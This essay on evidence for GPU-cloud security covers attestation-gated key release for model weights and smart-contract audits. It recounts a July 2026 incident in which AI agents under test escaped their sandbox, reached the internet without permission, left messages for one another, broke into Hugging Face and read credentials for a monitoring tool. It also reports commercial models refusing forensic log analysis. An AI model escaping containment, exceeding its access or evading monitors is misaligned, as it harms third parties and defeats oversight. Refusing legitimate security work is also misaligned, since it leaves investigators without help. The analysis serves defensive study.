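A FIPS 140 certificate is good evidence about the device it covers, and more specific than an ISO 27001 certificate. US agencies have to treat data as unencrypted if the module that encrypted it has not been validated. A customer should check which version of the standard a certificate refers to, because NIST planned to move the older FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list after September 21, 2026. Agencies could then rely on those modules only in existing systems.

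The certificate is much weaker evidence of who can use the key. The device authenticates callers by checking their credentials, but the company decides who gets those credentials. Suppose a cloud provider keeps its signing key in a device certified at the highest level. The provider's login service has the credentials to request signatures, and 40 engineers can change the service's code. One of them changes it to request a signature on a token for an ambassador's mailbox. The device accepts the credentials and signs the token. The engineer can now read the ambassador's mail, even though the key never left the device and the certificate is still accurate.

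A hardware security module would probably have prevented the leak that Microsoft first described, because the key would not have been in the crashed program's memory. The module would not have stopped the mail system from accepting a consumer key for business accounts.

Microsoft now also builds its own key-storage chip into Azure's infrastructure. According to its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), the company publishes firmware, drivers and other software for the chip, so outsiders can examine more than a certificate. Microsoft says the chip also supports a standard for binding it securely to a confidential computing environment. This could help restrict which software uses the keys.

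### Releasing a key only to approved software

A key service can require remote attestation before it hands over a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for this. Pattern Labs is an AI security company, and Anthropic develops the Claude models, so it has valuable weights to protect. For a model running in a confidential virtual machine, the design works roughly as follows:

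1. The model's owner encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays in the key service. The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The confidential virtual machine starts at the GPU cloud and fetches the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key.
3. The machine generates a temporary key pair and obtains an attestation report that contains its measurements and the temporary public key.
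4. A verifier checks that the report is genuine. The key service then compares the measurements with its policy, which names the approved ones.
5. If they match, the key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key, and sends it back.
6. The machine recovers the data key with its temporary private key, which exists only in protected memory, and decrypts the weights. It then encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU's own protected area.

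The provider's host software carries all these messages, so it could try to swap in its own public key at step 3. But the hardware's signature covers the temporary key, so the swap would invalidate the report.

Prompts can get similar protection if the user's app encrypts them for the attested machine, as Apple's phones do for PCC. An ordinary secure web connection may end at the provider's front-end server. The provider can then read the prompt before passing it on, even if the model runs in a confidential virtual machine.

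If the cloud provider runs the verifier in step 4, it is judging its own machines. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced an alternative for Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service in which several organizations can process data together without revealing it to one another or to Google. Customers can now have Intel's Trust Authority service verify the environment before they release any keys. Confidential Space also supports NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs.

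With this option, Google can no longer approve a bad report by itself. Customers who use Intel's processors then rely on Intel both to make the chip and to verify it, and an attacker who forges a report with a stolen Intel key, as in TEE.fail, might still obtain those customers' keys. The policy, rather than Intel's verification, still determines which software may receive a key.

### A policy that approves too much

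Suppose an AI company rents confidential virtual machines from a GPU cloud and runs its own key service. The provider builds the image (the packaged software each machine starts from) and releases a new one every two weeks. To avoid updating its policy each time, the company approves any image that carries the provider's signature.

On Monday the company's machine starts from image 41, which loads the model and does nothing else. The key service releases the data key, as it should. On Tuesday the provider builds image 42, which is the same except for a few lines that send the data key to one of the provider's servers. The provider signs image 42 and starts it on a genuine machine with the protected mode on.

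The hardware correctly reports the measurements of image 42, and the verifier, even an independent one, confirms that the report is genuine. The policy requires only the provider's signature, which image 42 has, so the key service releases the data key. The provider now has the key and can decrypt the model weights it was already storing.

Every component would have worked as designed. The company's log would contain an unfamiliar measurement, but the company would see it only after the key was gone. An employee who controlled the provider's signing key, or an outsider who had stolen it, could do the same without the provider's knowledge.

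A better policy lists the exact measurement of image 41, so that the key service refuses image 42 until the company has examined and approved it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the parties to be able to read the image's source code and confirm that the finished image matches it, because an image built by the provider alone gives the model's owner no assurance. Reviewing each image adds work for the company, but perhaps not too much. The image only has to load and run a model, so a well-designed one can serve many models and may not need frequent changes.

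The company also has to remove old images from the list. If image 30 has a known flaw, an attacker can start it on a genuine machine, let it receive the data key through the normal process, and exploit the flaw to extract the key. Under the signature rule, every image the provider has ever signed stays approved, including image 30. The policy should also refuse machines in debug mode, which lets someone outside watch what the protected software is doing.

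Even an exact list doesn't protect a key if an attacker can edit the list. In one of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's examples, an attacker takes over a model owner's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and gains access to the key with one simple policy change.

### Customer-held keys

The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient place for the key, and it may have built-in support for attestation. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider could bypass the policy and use the service to decrypt the weights, which is what the customer was trying to prevent.

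A customer can instead run the key service on its own machines or at a different provider. The GPU cloud then can't edit the policy, and the customer can log every request. If the customer restarts each of its eight servers once a month, it should see about eight key releases a month, and any extra release needs an explanation. For especially sensitive models, the customer can keep the key service disconnected except when a server needs to load the weights.

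In return, the customer has to build a secure key service and check attestation reports correctly, and mistakes are easy to make in both. A small company might well do this worse than AWS.

The third option is to run the key service inside the confidential environment, so that the key never exists anywhere else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. It can be awkward because some of these environments have no permanent storage, so the key would survive only while the machine kept running.

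Customer-held keys don't replace confidential computing. To run the model, the GPU cloud's machine has to receive the data key and decrypt the weights, and on an ordinary server the provider can read both from memory. Without confidential computing, controlling the key protects the stored weights and lets the customer refuse future requests, but a machine that has already loaded the weights can keep using them.

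### Whether another copy exists

Copying a key leaves the original unchanged, so examining the original can't show whether anyone has copied it. The strongest evidence available that a key hasn't been copied is a security module's signed statement that it generated the key and won't export it, provided the module has no flaw that lets the key out. But owners often want a backup, because if they lose the only key they can't decrypt the stored weights. The evidence then has to cover the backup as well.

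Logs can show every key release that the key service handles, but they can't rule out a leak by a route that nobody thought to log, such as a copy of a crashed program's memory. Microsoft knew that someone else had its key, and after nine months it still had no evidence of how they got it. A provider therefore can't conclude that its key hasn't been copied just because it has found no sign of a copy.

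A stolen key is less dangerous if it is hard to use unnoticed. A thief with a signing key has to present forged tokens to the provider's services, where a record of issued tokens can expose them. But someone who steals an encryption key and the encrypted weights can decrypt the weights on a private computer without the owner noticing. The encrypted files therefore need guarding too, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using the same key to protect too many copies of a model.

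The thief may not need the key if an unencrypted copy of the weights still exists. Unless the owner trained the model in a protected environment, the weights were unencrypted before they were prepared for inference. If a GPU cloud hosted the training on ordinary servers, a copy may still be on one of its disks. For the most sensitive models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose either destroying the unencrypted weights immediately after encrypting them or training the model in a protected environment too.

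## Incident response and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In the 2023 key theft, the State Department noticed the intruders before Microsoft did. A provider has no easy way to prove beforehand that it would do better. An auditor can read the provider's response plan, watch a drill and, as in a SOC 2 examination, check how staff handled past incidents, but only those that someone noticed.

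Suppose two GPU clouds each suffer ten intrusions in a year. The first detects nine and the second detects one, and both follow their response procedures for each intrusion they detect. The auditor finds nine well-handled tickets at the first provider and one at the second, so the second may look safer.

A provider can get better evidence by hiring testers to break in without warning the staff on duty. The testers know how many times they got in, so a missed intrusion counts against the provider. Such tests are expensive, though, and a few of them prove little. A provider that detects only 55% of intrusions would still catch five out of five about one time in 20, because

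0.55^5 ≈ 0.05.

When SemiAnalysis or anyone else reports a flaw to a provider, the response shows how quickly the provider fixes a problem it has been told about, but not whether it would have noticed an intruder using the flaw.

The remaining evidence comes from real incidents. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is unusually well documented because the victim and the company responsible both published detailed accounts. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, so the case applies to GPU clouds only by analogy. But it also processes many customers' data on shared Kubernetes clusters and holds credentials that an intruder can use to move between clusters.

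### The dates

While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, AI agents (models that run commands and take other actions by themselves) escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. The two companies' accounts give these dates:

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to unexpected activity by agents, but they let the test continue |
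| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet from the rebuilt server |
| July 9 | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack |
| July 11 | Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 13 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off network access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
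| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| July 20 | The two companies connect their investigations |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| July 27 | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first obtained data from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 on July 11. Their last action came at 14:14 on July 13, about 58 hours later. This fits the "two and a half days inside our infrastructure" in Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Some accounts, including Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, date the attack from July 9, when the agents were still preparing on other companies' services.

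### Detection and containment at Hugging Face

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, Hugging Face credits its own AI with the detection. A language model sorts the signals from the company's security tools, and a combination of these signals exposed the intrusion.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a company blog's summary of the later timeline, reports that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or put them together in time. TryHackMe, a security training site, adds that the alert did not trigger the on-call team. July 11 and 12 were a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests this was not the case before.

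The July 16 statement dates the detection only to "earlier this week". If that means Monday, July 13, the agents had by then been extracting data for at least 43 hours. They had gained administrator access to several clusters well before that, less than 13 hours after running their first command on a Hugging Face server. A GPU cloud that waits until Monday morning to review weekend alerts would probably be too late to stop an attacker this fast.

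To contain the intrusion, Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, which made it difficult to work out which credentials they had stolen. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, so replacing only those would have left the rest working. Hugging Face also began replacing other secrets as a precaution, which is safer because it doesn't depend on a complete list of what was stolen.

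The investigators ran into another problem when they tried to use AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. The commercial models they tried first, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, blocked many of the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and did in hours what it said would usually take days. A drill with harmless sample data would not have revealed this problem.

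### The earlier alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI's own report supports the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on a server meant for distributing software packages, and some agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

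An auditor who sampled that alert could easily have passed it, because the tool worked, people investigated promptly and identified the cause correctly, and someone made a decision. To see that the decision was wrong, the auditor would have had to understand what the agents could do, which OpenAI's own responders had apparently underestimated.

The next alert came on July 5, after the agents had overloaded the same server. This time responders found that agents had administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the credentials, blocked use of the flaw and put a rebuilt server online early on July 6. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. Less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents used it to reach the internet again. The response had removed one route, but the agents still had a reason to look for others and a server they could use to find them.

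OpenAI then received no alert that led it to the problem until 12:03 on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. That alert concerned attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which were not part of the chain that led to Hugging Face. When OpenAI (2026) first announced its responsibility, it wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the July 19 activity, but a reader could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face.

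Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool. An intruder with those credentials might be able to interfere with the tool meant to detect it. OpenAI reported shutting down all work with the family of models on July 23, then found one more version still running and shut it down on July 29.

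OpenAI now has a monitor that examines models' written reasoning and actions. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI built the current version knowing what had happened, so catching this particular attack is a fairly easy test. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. A few unannounced tests could show whether staff meet these new targets, which would be better evidence.

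### How the companies identified the source

On July 16, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not which model the agent used or who ran it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this inquiry to July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI's later written report has July 17.)

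On July 20, while investigating the alert on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and it asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because the intruder had stolen them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account in its own investigation.

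Hugging Face and the company responsible for the intrusion had each found the same credentials, server name and account, which is strong evidence that they were investigating the same incident. But identifying the source took a week after containment, and it depended on the responsible company investigating and then asking Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials, which a criminal group would not have done.

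### What customers learned, and when

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days after stopping it. The statement advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity, which was useful even to people whose data was safe. The company did not yet know whether the intruder had reached customers' data. By July 27, it had reported that the only customer content accessed was a set of test solutions in five datasets, and that the agents had also read some search query records.

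The early account was therefore incomplete, and the full one came 16 days after the first theft of data. Publishing in two stages seems right, because a tenant can replace a password on the first day but may need the full account to decide whether its model weights are safe.

Some of the other people affected waited longer to be notified. OpenAI found that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack. The activity began by July 9, and on July 28 OpenAI wrote that it would "continue to notify service owners directly".

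Cutting off the agents also didn't recover what they had taken. They had put some of their material in public repositories, where the security firm HiddenLayer found it. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* describes a catalog of 547 objects. The firm retrieved 510 of them, including stolen files with their contents "largely intact". Others could have downloaded them too, so a provider that reports who broke in should also report who else could have seen the stolen data.

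### Checking the published accounts

An outsider can compare Hugging Face's account with OpenAI's. Each company has reasons to play down its own mistakes, but neither controls the other's report. For example, according to OpenAI's report, agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In its first statement, Hugging Face had mentioned only "part of our production infrastructure".

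The two companies' accounts also differ on two points. According to noze, Hugging Face's timeline shows agents running commands with full control of an outside machine from 04:01 on July 9, whereas OpenAI's first confirmed instance is at 11:34. Hugging Face found no unauthorized changes to its code, but OpenAI describes an agent modifying a private repository and opening a draft request to merge the change, after which the branch was deleted. Both could be true if Hugging Face meant that nothing unauthorized remained. Neither difference changes the overall story, though a customer whose software depended on that code would want the second explained.

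HiddenLayer's collection is a third source, and HiddenLayer identified the repositories through its monitoring during the incident. Outsiders can also check one of Hugging Face's reassurances, that its published software packages match their expected hashes, by comparing copies saved before July with the current ones.

The claims that matter most to customers are harder to check because they are about what did not happen. Hugging Face relied on its network records to rule out a bulk theft from one internal database, and outsiders don't have those records. Much of the reconstruction in its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) also depended on luck, because it used logs that the agents could have deleted. During its response, the company retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the outside machine they had used as a base, and compared the actions listed in them with its own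 records.

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings. It also let in three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that the researchers worked at OpenAI for six days in total and that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. The report is useful outside evidence about what the agents did and why, but it was not an audit of OpenAI's incident response, and six days is a short time to reconstruct events that began in May.

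### Few reports from GPU clouds

GPU clouds have published very little of this kind about intrusions into their own systems. Part of the reason may be the contract terms that forbid CoreWeave to discuss an incident without Meta's approval. Companies may also stay quiet until another company discloses an incident first. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during testing.

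In the Hugging Face case, the agents used an outside machine as their base, and it ran on Modal, a cloud computing service that rents out GPUs. A Modal customer had left an application open to the internet without a login, and the agents gained full control of that customer's container. Forlini reported that Hugging Face had to edit its timeline to make clear that Modal itself was not hacked. Modal says that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", and OpenAI's findings support this.

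The intrusion is modest evidence for Modal's isolation. Highly capable attackers controlled a container there for days, and nobody has reported that they escaped it. But they may not have tried hard to escape, because they only needed somewhere to work from. The case also shows that a GPU cloud's incident response has to cover attacks launched from its machines as well as attacks on them.

GPU clouds can see less of an intrusion than Hugging Face could, because Hugging Face was able to examine records from inside the machines that processed its customers' data. A provider that rents out bare-metal servers sees much less of what happens on them, and with confidential computing it is not supposed to see inside at all. Keeping its own staff out therefore limits how far a provider can promise to notice an intruder on those machines. It can still monitor the network, the management systems and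 the use of keys, but tenants have to monitor what happens inside the machines they rent.

### Legal deadlines for reporting

The law can force a provider to report an incident that it would rather keep quiet. Two EU laws and two US rules are especially relevant:

| Rule | Who reports | Main deadlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIS2 (EU) | Cloud and data-center providers, among others | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report a month after that notice |
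| DORA (EU) | Banks and other financial firms | Within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major and normally 24 hours of becoming aware, an update 72 hours after the first notice, final report a month after the update |
| Securities disclosure (US) | Companies listed in the US | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material to investors |
| CIRCIA (US) | Companies in critical infrastructure | 72 hours after reasonably believing that a serious incident has occurred, 24 hours after paying a ransom |

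These incident-reporting rules are at different stages. DORA has applied since January 2025. NIS2 is a directive, so each member state must write it into national law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its rule in 2023. CIRCIA became law in 2022, but companies don't have to report under it until a final rule takes effect. The responsible agency proposed a rule in 2024 and later postponed the final version to May 2026, so a customer should check its current status before relying on it.

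None of these rules guarantees that a tenant will hear about an intrusion within a fixed number of hours. Under NIS2, providers report to the authorities and have to tell customers "where appropriate". Under DORA, a bank reports to its supervisor, so it needs a contract that requires its GPU cloud to pass on the facts in time. The US securities rule requires a public notice only if the incident is material to investors. The theft of a start-up's model weights could ruin the start-up and still be immaterial to a provider with billions of dollars in revenue.

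The deadlines also start when the company becomes aware of an incident or judges it serious, not when the intruder gets in, so they never start for a provider that doesn't notice the intrusion. Suppose an EU provider had suffered the same intrusion as Hugging Face that weekend and discovered it at noon on Monday, July 13. Its early warning would be due at noon on Tuesday and its fuller notice at noon on Thursday. If its staff had recognized the first signals on Saturday, both would have been due about two days earlier.

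### Security bulletins

Large providers publish much more about flaws than about intrusions. In February 2025, for example, Google Cloud issued a bulletin about a flaw in AMD processors that Google's own researchers had found. The flaw let someone with administrator rights on the physical server load altered microcode, the processor's low-level instructions, and so undermine the protection of a confidential virtual machine. Google had already fixed its servers and told customers they didn't need to do anything.

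Customers could also check the fix themselves by comparing the minimum firmware versions listed in the bulletin with the versions in their own machines' attestation reports.

After a bulletin like this, a customer that runs its own key service still has to change the service's policy to refuse the older firmware. The customer also can't tell from the new version number whether anyone used the flaw before the fix. For that, it depends on the provider's logs and on someone having looked at them.

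## Smart-contract audits and the Balancer loss of 2025, compared with GPU clouds

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. Many smart contracts hold money and pay it out according to their own rules. On a public blockchain, anyone can read a contract's compiled code and follow the payments it makes, and many projects also publish their auditors' reports. After a theft, outsiders can therefore work out what the auditors examined and what they missed, which is rarely possible with a GPU cloud.

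### How a contract audit works

The auditors begin with a fixed version of the code. In May 2020, ConsenSys Diligence (2020) reviewed the first version of Balancer, an exchange where users trade cryptocurrencies against pools that other users have funded. The report identifies the code by its commit hash, so a reader can retrieve the same version. It also lists the files in scope, names the two reviewers and gives the effort as four person-weeks.

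The reviewers read the code, looking for ways to make it do something its developers didn't intend. They also run automated tools, commonly fuzzers, which try huge numbers of random transactions to find one that breaks a stated rule, such as "nobody can withdraw more than they own".

The auditors then grade each problem by severity. Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024), a six-week review of the exchange's third version, lists 21 findings, ten of them informational. Three are high severity, and each could have let someone drain the contract that holds the pools' money.

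After the developers fix the problems, the auditors check the fixes and name the final version of the code in their report. For example, Nethermind (2024) lists a final commit for each of four code repositories in its audit of an exchange built from Balancer's code. The report also grades the documentation "High" and the tests "Medium".

Anyone can check that a smart contract runs the code its auditors read. A compiler turns the source code into bytecode, which the blockchain stores. To do the check, they compile the audited source with the same compiler and settings and see whether the result matches the stored bytecode. Amazon doesn't offer its customers a comparable check of the verified Nitro engine, and Apple doesn't offer one for Private Cloud Compute's source code.

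This check is not enough for contracts that pass their work to a second contract, because someone may have the power to replace the second one. A customer has to check both contracts and find out who, if anyone, has that power.

### Contests, bounties and proofs

Some projects also hold an audit contest, in which anyone can review the code for a few weeks and the people who report valid flaws share a prize. The projects usually pay more for serious flaws and less for flaws that many people found. A contest can attract far more reviewers than a firm would assign, but none of them is responsible for reading every file.

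A bug bounty continues after launch. In 2024 Balancer offered up to 1,000 ETH (Ethereum's currency) for a critical flaw, or roughly $3.6 million at November 2025 prices. Balancer's *Bug Bounty* limited rewards to flaws in the contracts, excluding those in the company's web interfaces and servers.

Contracts also suit formal verification, because they are shorter than a hypervisor and their rules are often mathematical. The security firm Certora has a tool, the Prover, that checks whether a rule holds for every possible input. As with Amazon's proof, the result depends on whether people chose the right rule.

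Balancer's second version, v2, had audits, a bounty and proofs. Attackers still emptied many of its pools on November 3, 2025.

### The rounding fault

AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* puts the amount stolen at $121.1 million, based on Balancer's account. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) gives a total of over $125 million, including losses at other projects that had copied Balancer's code. On the day of the hack, Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) cited an estimate of about $128 million.

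The fault was in how the contracts rounded numbers. They calculate in whole numbers of very small units, with 10^18 units to one ETH. When a trader asked for a specific amount of a token from a pool, the contract multiplied that amount by the token's exchange rate, rounded the result down, and used it to calculate what the trader owed.

Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), who work at the audit firm OpenZeppelin, give the numbers from one of the attacker's trades. The exchange rate was about 1.058 and the attacker asked for 17 units:

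17 × 1.058 ≈ 17.99, which the contract rounded down to 17.

The contract should have counted almost 18 units, so it undercounted by more than 5%. If the attacker had asked for 17 whole tokens, or 17 × 10^18 units, the contract would still have lost less than one unit to rounding, which wouldn't have mattered.

Seventeen units are worth far less than a cent, so the attacker needed a way to make the error count. Each pool issues shares to its depositors, and in these pools people could trade the shares like any other token. Balancer also let a trader make a whole series of trades and settle only at the end. The attack went roughly like this:

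1. The attacker traded shares it didn't yet own for nearly all the money in a pool, leaving balances of about 100,000 units or less.
2. It then traded in groups of three. The first trade set up the balances so that the next would lose as much as possible to rounding, the second took 17 units too cheaply, and the third reset the balances.
3. Each group lowered the contract's estimate of what the pool was worth, and the price of a share fell with it.
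4. The attacker bought back the shares it owed at the low price and kept the rest of the money.

If the attacker sold the shares for $1 each and bought them back for 50 cents, it would have kept half the proceeds.

### Eleven audits by four firms

Balancer listed 11 audits of v2 and related contracts, by OpenZeppelin, Trail of Bits, Certora and ABDK. Several covered contracts unrelated to the fault, and some took place before the fault existed, so fewer than 11 could have found it.

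At first, the multiplication adjusted only for each token's number of decimal places, which caused no rounding error. A comment in the code warned that replacing the function that supplied the multiplier would change this. In July 2021 the developers began replacing it in new kinds of pool to account for exchange rates. The Composable Stable Pool, the type the attackers mostly targeted, followed in September under an earlier name.

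These are the audits that came closest to the fault:

| Auditor and date | What it covered | Why the fault survived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenZeppelin, early 2021 | Original stable pool | The fault did not exist yet |
| Trail of Bits, April 2021 | Original stable pool | The fault did not exist yet |
| OpenZeppelin, August–September 2021 | Changes to the stable pool | The new pools were out of scope |
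| Trail of Bits, October 2021 | Two of the new pool types | It reported the rounding as "undetermined severity" |
| Trail of Bits, September 2022 | Composable Stable Pool | The mathematical library was out of scope |
| Certora, September 2022 | Composable Stable Pool | It proved rules that the fault did not break |

Someone who read that four firms had audited Balancer might think that all four had checked the same code. Suppose that each firm has a 70% chance of catching a given flaw in the code it examines. If four firms examine the same code independently, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is

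0.3^4 ≈ 0.008, or less than 1%.

If each firm examines a different part, only one of them can catch the flaw, and the chance of missing it is 30%. In 2022 two firms examined the right pool, but neither examined its arithmetic closely. Trail of Bits's review excluded the math library, and Certora replaced the library's functions with simplified versions to make its proofs manageable.

### What the auditors said afterwards

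Brener and colleagues stress that OpenZeppelin never audited the faulty pools. One of the new pool types entered the repository during the firm's second audit, and another entered ten days after that audit ended. Brener and colleagues conclude that projects should keep a long-term security partner who reviews every change. OpenZeppelin sells that service, but the dates when the pool types were added support the argument.

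Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) confirms that the attackers used the same flaw the firm had reported in 2021. At the time, the firm couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit the rounding in the pools it was reviewing, so it recommended more fuzzing. The industry didn't regard arithmetic as a major risk in 2021. Rounding faults have since emptied other projects, and Trail of Bits has become stricter. It rated the arithmetic in some of Balancer's pools "Moderate" in 2021, and would now rate any project without a thorough rounding strategy "Weak".

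Certora is the most critical of its own work. Its *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that the firm had proved two main rules about the pools: users' balances never add up to more than the total number of shares, and nobody can create new shares without adding to the pool's assets. Both proofs were correct, but neither rule stops a trader from gaining a little on each trade.

Certora names two rules that would have revealed the fault. Trading one token for another and back should never leave the trader with more than they started with, and no operation should reduce the value of a share. Both rules are easy to understand, yet nobody had checked them on these pools in four years.

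All three firms have a reputation to protect, so each might be expected to emphasize the limits of its own assignment. But anyone can look up the versions, dates and scopes they cite, while Delve's customers had no comparable way to check what their auditors had tested.

### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, attackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a Dubai exchange, in the largest cryptocurrency theft in history. The wallet contract that held the money was not faulty. It released funds only when several employees had approved a transaction, which they did through a website run by another company, Safe.

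Earlier that month, the attackers had tricked one of Safe's developers and taken over his computer. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, they stole temporary credentials for Safe's AWS account. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* explains that they then altered the code of Safe's website. Bybit's employees saw a routine transfer on screen, but the transaction they approved replaced the contract behind their wallet with one the attackers controlled. The employees' signing devices didn't show enough detail to reveal this.

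Safe hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. Ledger Insights' *Bybit crypto hack* reports that the investigation found the wallet contract was never compromised. An auditor who had passed that contract would have been right, and its bytecode would have matched the source until the employees signed.

Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published on the day of the theft, wrongly assumed that the attackers had broken into the employees' own computers. Its broader diagnosis has proved more accurate. Two weeks earlier, when asked whether 2025 would bring a billion-dollar theft, one of the firm's engineers had predicted that any such theft would come from an operational failure.

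A bounty like Balancer's wouldn't have paid anyone for finding a way to alter the website. Threat modeling might have helped. In this kind of review, reviewers map the people, computers and procedures around a system and ask how an attacker could get from one to the next. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends, for example, that signers use a separate computer to check what they are signing. The firm says most clients decline to publish these reviews, so an industry that publishes audits of its code keeps its operational reviews private, much as GPU clouds do.

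In a similar theft in April 2026, an attacker took $292 million from KelpDAO, whose contract released the money exactly as designed. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) reports that the contract accepted messages from another blockchain if a single outside signer approved them, and the attacker had compromised that signer. A banner on Hacken's *Bybit Hack Investigation* lists 67 incidents and $764 million in losses for the second quarter of 2026, with 88% attributed to operational failures. Hacken and Runtime Verification both sell security services, but the KelpDAO theft alone would account for more than a third of those losses.

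### Do audited contracts lose less?

Comparing the total losses of audited and unaudited contracts could be badly misleading, because audited contracts tend to hold more money and so attract more attackers.

Suppose 1,000 audited contracts hold $10 million each and 1,000 unaudited contracts hold $100,000 each. Audits halve the share of contracts with a serious flaw, from 20% to 10%. Attackers find every flaw but ignore contracts that hold less than $1 million. They steal $1 billion from 100 audited contracts and nothing from the unaudited ones. Someone who looked only at the losses would wrongly conclude that audits make contracts less safe.

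The bias can also go the other way. A team that pays for an audit probably also writes better tests and hires more experienced developers, so it might have lost less money even without the audit.

It isn't always clear which contracts count as audited, either. Balancer counts if one audit of the project is enough, but perhaps not if an auditor must have examined the faulty arithmetic. A few thefts account for so much of the stolen money that reclassifying Balancer or KelpDAO could reverse the result.

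Evidence from the audits avoids some of these problems. Trail of Bits found the three ways to drain Balancer v3 before attackers did. Brener and colleagues count more than 700 critical and high-severity flaws that OpenZeppelin has found before launch. Auditors do catch serious mistakes, though attackers might never have found some of them, and the count doesn't include the flaws that the auditors missed.

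A better test would be to give auditors code with known flaws and count how many they find. Doing this with human auditors is expensive, but researchers now routinely do it with AI.

### AI systems that look for flaws

EVMbench, a test that OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, gives AI agents contracts with known flaws and scores the agents separately on finding, fixing and exploiting the flaws. The exploiting score is probably the easiest to interpret, because it depends on whether the agent takes the money on a test copy of the blockchain.

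The score for finding flaws is based mostly on flaws from public audits, so an agent gets no credit for finding one that the human auditors missed, which would be the most valuable kind. Models may also have seen some of the audit reports during training, so results on contracts written after a model's training ended are better evidence of how it would do on new code.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, that AI techniques for detecting faulty or fraudulent contracts work best in controlled settings with plenty of training data. The work they describe has mostly used simple machine learning, so their remark is weaker evidence about agents that can read a contract, write an attack and test it.

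AI already helps to find flaws in GPU clouds. When SemiAnalysis tested 25 providers, Nanos and colleagues wrote much of the attack code by hand or with open-weight models, and used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether it worked. The most capable commercial models often refused to help. GPT-5.6 Sol's checks were useful because one of the open models sometimes reported flaws that weren't there.

Cheap AI auditors reduce the value of an old audit, because an attacker can run a new model on every contract that has ever been public, including those audited in 2021. Defenders can do the same, but they may not be able to fix what they find. Balancer, for example, describes its core v2 contracts as immutable, meaning that nobody, including the developers, can change them.

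### The two kinds of evidence compared

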